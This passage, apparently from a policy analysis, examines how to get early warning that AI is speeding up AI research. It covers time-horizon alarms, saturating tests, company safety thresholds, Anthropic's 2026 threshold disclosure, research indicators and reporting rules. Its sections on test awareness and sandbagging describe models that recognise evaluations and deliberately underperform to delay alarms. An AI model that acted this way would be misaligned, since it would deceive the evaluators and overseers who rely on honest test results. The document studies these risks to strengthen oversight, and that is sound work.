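| Automated coding and experiments | Contests to train a small model quickly; the index from Vals AI | Work with no quick score; whether more code means faster research |
| Independent work on long projects | METR's time horizons | Untidy work that depends on knowing a project; projects lasting months |
| Research judgement | METR's Sunlight and evaluation-design tasks; Anthropic's test of next steps | Choices whose results take months to appear; there are also too few tasks to show a trend |
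| Learning from little feedback | How much better models predict experiments after seeing similar ones | Lasting improvement from a model's own work |
| Cheap inference | Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Changes in profit margins; how much computing a research task needs |
| Robots and chip production | Robot benchmarks; growth in the world's stock of AI chips | Whether robots can build, equip and repair a factory |
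| No single capability | Pace of a company's models on a combined index, including unreleased models | What caused a change of pace |

### How many months an alarm would give

Time horizons have the longest record of any of these tests of research ability, so they are the easiest to turn into an alarm. Suppose AI progress would become dangerously fast once models could do tasks of a certain length. An alarm goes off when the 50% time horizon reaches a fraction f of that length. If horizons double every T months and experts need a months to assess the situation, the time left to act is

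T × log₂(1/f) − a.

If an alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous horizon, the horizon has to double twice more to reach the dangerous level. That takes 7.2 months at the present pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or 3.6 months if progress becomes twice as fast. An assessment as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic takes about 2.5 months, leaving about 4.7 months at the present pace and about one month at the faster pace.

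| Alarm set at | Time to act at the present pace | Time to act if the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Half the dangerous horizon | 1.1 months | None; the assessment ends about three weeks too late |
| A quarter | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |
| An eighth | 8.3 months | 2.9 months |
| A sixteenth | 11.9 months | 4.7 months |

Nobody knows which horizon is the dangerous one, and the choice greatly affects when an alarm would go off. If it is one working month, or 167 hours, an alarm set at an eighth of that would already have gone off, because the best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026. An alarm set at a quarter would go off around the end of January 2027. If the dangerous horizon is six working months, an alarm set at a quarter would not go off until about November 2027.

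Measurement errors can use up most of the warning time. If METR's tasks understated the true time horizon by a factor of 2.3, which its margin of error allows, an alarm set at a quarter of the horizon it is meant to warn about would leave about ten days to act after an eleven-week assessment.

Setting the alarm lower gives more time but also causes more false alarms, and people may stop responding to them. Shortening the assessment also gives more time, without adding false alarms. If evaluators already had access to a company's data and needed only three weeks, an alarm at a quarter would leave almost three months instead of one at the doubled pace. Companies could also decide in advance what they will do when an alarm goes off, so they do not spend the remaining weeks arguing about it.

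### Why tests stop working

Models now outgrow tests within months. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find the upper limit of the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. The model still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more hard tasks to establish a limit by testing alone.

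As a result, outside evaluators depend more on what a company tells them. METR based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, background knowledge of earlier models, and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. It supplemented these with its own tests, which it ran over ten working days. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

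Anthropic's own tests have the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company's clearest evaluations could no longer measure gains in capability. In November, harder tasks from Kinniment and colleagues made some further gains measurable. But if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that models complete half the time will quadruple in about seven months.

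Harder tests need new measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks, and measuring this for a set of month-long tasks would cost millions of dollars. The results are also hard to compare over time. As Chan and colleagues explain, the results of trials with people depend on who takes part, and human performance is less reproducible than an AI's.

Evaluators could avoid some of the cost by comparing each new model with older ones. Anyone with access to an older model can run it on a new task to see whether AI has improved. This doesn't show how close AI is to replacing researchers, so evaluators would still need people to attempt some of the tasks.

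### When a model knows it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks published with the model, covers one version of this, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Those results are best considered alongside the evidence on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

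Most research on this subject concerns misbehaviour, but the problem also affects tests of ability. A model that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would delay the alarm. If it scored as though its time horizon were half the true length, the warning would come one doubling, or 3.6 months, late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate danger. This is sandbagging spread thinly over many tasks, which makes it harder to notice.

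Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's test results with its work on real projects. A model that fails at debugging in a test but fixes similar faults for the company's engineers every week is probably not showing its full ability in the test. This comparison requires internal records, though, and it can't reveal an ability that the model hides everywhere. Such a model would not yet be speeding up research, but it could suddenly start.

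### The models that outsiders do not see

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's researchers could use such a model to build the next one while outsiders were still testing the previous one.

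An outside test can therefore meet the first two conditions and still come too late. If an alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous horizon and the assessment takes eleven weeks, 4.7 months of warning remain when outsiders can test the model as soon as the company starts using it. If they have to wait three months, only 1.7 months remain, and none if the pace of progress also doubles.

The same model may also do more inside the company than in an outsider's test. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than the public can. An evaluator with a small budget may let one agent try a problem once, while the company's researchers may have hundreds of agents try it and keep the best result.

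Companies could deal with this by testing each model before staff use it widely, and again as its use grows. Anthropic's August report has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. Outside evaluators could do the same only if the company gave them access to unfinished models, which are among its most closely guarded property.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has built a set of tests of how well models do AI research, and combines the results into an RSI (recursive self-improvement) index. According to The Decoder, the tasks come from real research. Models have to debug research systems, speed up the low-level code that runs on chips, improve training recipes, run machine-learning experiments and make another model better.

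GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also described a demonstration in which Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, the smallest of the three. Sol's instructions included how to configure the training, which chips to use and how to check the run. Kathy Shi, a researcher at OpenAI, said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

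The index matches AI research better than a general coding benchmark does. But a difference of 16.2 points does not show how much faster research became, or how much room the index has left to measure further gains. If the score rose from 80 to 96, for example, OpenAI would soon need a new test. OpenAI could make the index far more useful as a warning by publishing each model's full scores and how much that model sped up its research teams.

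In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI did not consider the gain large enough to class any of the three models as "High" capability in AI self-improvement, though it classed all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

### Where the companies draw their lines

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count AI research among these capabilities, but they define the danger differently. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Anthropic still listed its policy as current in December.

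| Company | Threshold | Evidence that would show it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | The company's judgement of its models and of its observed or expected pace | Stronger security, logging and alignment checks, with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Capability tests and expert judgement | Security controls that meet a High standard |
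| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The AI scientist as an early sign, the faster progress as a late one | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Early-warning tests and the observed pace | Higher security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
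| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Early-warning tests | Still higher security, and the same safety review |

OpenAI's High threshold is the earliest of these, but its wording is very open to interpretation. By mid-August 2026, the company's agents were working about three times as many hours as its staff, though often with human help. One could reasonably call that an assistant for every researcher, or object that a capable mid-career engineer needs much less supervision.

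Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the most exact definition of an acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must either observe or expect such a doubling, and it must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

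In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together gives a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27 instead of their usual three, which makes software progress three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic stresses that doubling its researchers' productivity is not enough.

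The threshold comes late, because AI must already be contributing a great deal to research by the time overall progress has doubled. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding consequences.

The consequences have also changed. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

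For automated research, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems, and systematically check Claude's behaviour. It recommends that the industry go further and protect models even from attackers backed by the most powerful states. Work on that scale could easily take longer than the 4.7 months in the lead-time calculation, so an alarm would be most useful if much of the work had already begun.

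### What happened when a threshold came close

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is the best available trial of such a threshold. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the company's tests of how well models work independently had become too easy.

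METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have rejected that claim on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the claim because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that its argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

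In its August report, Anthropic still estimated its speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the report on 5 November and agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) describes how Anthropic on 2 November amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened. The version filed a week earlier contained no such statement.

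Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced in a second amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

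If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the announcement came almost four months late, slightly longer than time horizons take to double. METR's review also came nearly four months after the date it covered. At twice the present pace, horizons would double twice in that time, so even an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous horizon would give no useful warning.

The case also supports basing thresholds partly on forecasts. Because the policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, the company could act without waiting for a particular model to pass a test. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Cotra compared METR's public findings with the policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had redacted the main evidence for those findings.

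Well-informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, Mowshowitz points out, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. An alarm that depends on experts noticing a change in the trend could therefore fail even when they are paying close attention.

### Measuring the research itself

A company can also track its research directly, by recording who does the work, where the money goes and how quickly methods improve. Chan and colleagues propose 14 such measurements. Some are tests or surveys, and others come from records that companies already keep. The table lists five that bear on the speed of research, with Chan and colleagues' ratings.

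| Indicator | Possible sign of automation | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Large, sustained falls | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | The cause may not be AI |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Larger gains | High | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| How researchers spend their time | More time directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | Software cannot record thinking away from a screen |
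| AI's part in major decisions | Staff adopt AI recommendations with little change | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies may keep hiring until automation is almost complete |

Chan and colleagues also recommend tracking how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to computing. For example, if a company that spends $1 billion on staff and $1 billion on computing raises its computing budget to $4 billion, the computing share rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The extra money may pay for AI agents that do researchers' work, or simply for larger experiments.

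To distinguish the two, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report their spending on each input, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and what share of advances AI makes. Outsiders could then estimate how close a company is to self-sustaining acceleration without learning any of its new methods.

A company could measure AI's share of advances by logging every improvement that goes into a new model and the computing power each one saves. If efficiency triples in a year and the improvements that AI made alone account for a factor of 1.4, AI's share is ln 1.4 / ln 3, or about 31 per cent. Credit is hard to divide when a person has the idea and an agent tests it, but a simple rule would be good enough to show a trend if companies applied it the same way every quarter.

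These measurements track real research speed better than benchmarks do, and a model cannot distort them just by recognising a test. But some of them, like benchmarks, approach a maximum. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code, so that figure can hardly rise further, however much Claude improves. The share of work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision was 26 per cent in August, so it can still rise much further.

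Their main weakness as a warning is that they record what has already happened. Frequent reporting would reduce the delay. If the supervised share grew exponentially from 1 per cent in March, it doubled about every month. At that rate, a company reporting quarterly could have reached 7 per cent before its next report. Monthly figures would have shown the trend while AI was still doing a small part of the work.

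Several indicators are more informative together than any one alone. If a company's researchers rely on AI for a growing number of major decisions while reviewers find more faults in AI-written work, the company may be automating faster than it can check the results. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose recording faults in AI-generated work, attempts by AI systems to undermine research, and what AI may do without human approval.

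### What companies have to report

According to GovAI, the companies' voluntary frameworks are a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. As a result, what a company has to reveal depends partly on the thresholds it chose for itself.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

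None of these laws specifically requires companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research. SB 53's rules on internal use come closest, because they cover models that a company has not released. But a company can describe its risks without disclosing its uplift from AI, its spending on each input or its algorithmic progress.

The most important disclosure of 2026, Anthropic's November statements about the threshold, came about through securities law. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and Anthropic made the statements in its prospectus. This is a poor substitute for a reporting rule. It applies only to companies that sell shares, and it leaves the details to their lawyers. A prospectus is also meant to attract investors, and a statement that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research may attract them as well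 as warn them.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, starting with AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI to undermine research, how computing power is divided, and computing's share of spending. Governments could publish totals for the whole industry and keep each company's figures private. Toby Ord's proposal to make companies report the time between generations of AI would fit into the same system. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and see METR's complete findings, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

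Outside audits are another option. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. As of August 2026 it had not done so, according to The Next Web. METR's later review covered only the section on automated research.

### Secrecy and cost

Companies have a real reason for secrecy, which Anthropic gave for its redactions to METR's assessment. A detailed account of where AI saves the most time would show competitors what to copy, and could speed up the race that the warning system is meant to monitor.

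Much of the information a warning needs is less revealing than that. The fraction of a research budget that goes to inference shows how much a company relies on AI labour, but not how it trains its models. Industry totals reveal even less, but they protect companies less well when only a few contribute. If three companies contribute to an average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. To avoid this, a government office or auditor could collect the separate figures and publish only whether any company had passed an agreed level.

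One drawback of confidential reporting is that the public has to trust whoever reads the reports. METR reduced this problem by keeping the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing information was important to the findings. A legal reporting system could require a similar statement each time.

Running these tests takes little staff time by the industry's standards. METR's assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take nine or ten full-time evaluators, plus the time of the companies' own staff. It would be harder to find enough people who understand AI research at that level and do not already work for an AI company.

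The 14 measurements vary more in difficulty and expense. Companies can run a survey or count their researchers with little extra effort. Time-tracking software raises concerns about employees' privacy, and a system that traces faults in AI-written work needs engineers to build and maintain it. To estimate algorithmic efficiency accurately, a company may have to train extra models it doesn't intend to sell, though Chan and colleagues suggest saving money by concentrating on improvements made after the main training run. Companies would spend even less on rough estimates from models they have already trained, and could start making them immediately.
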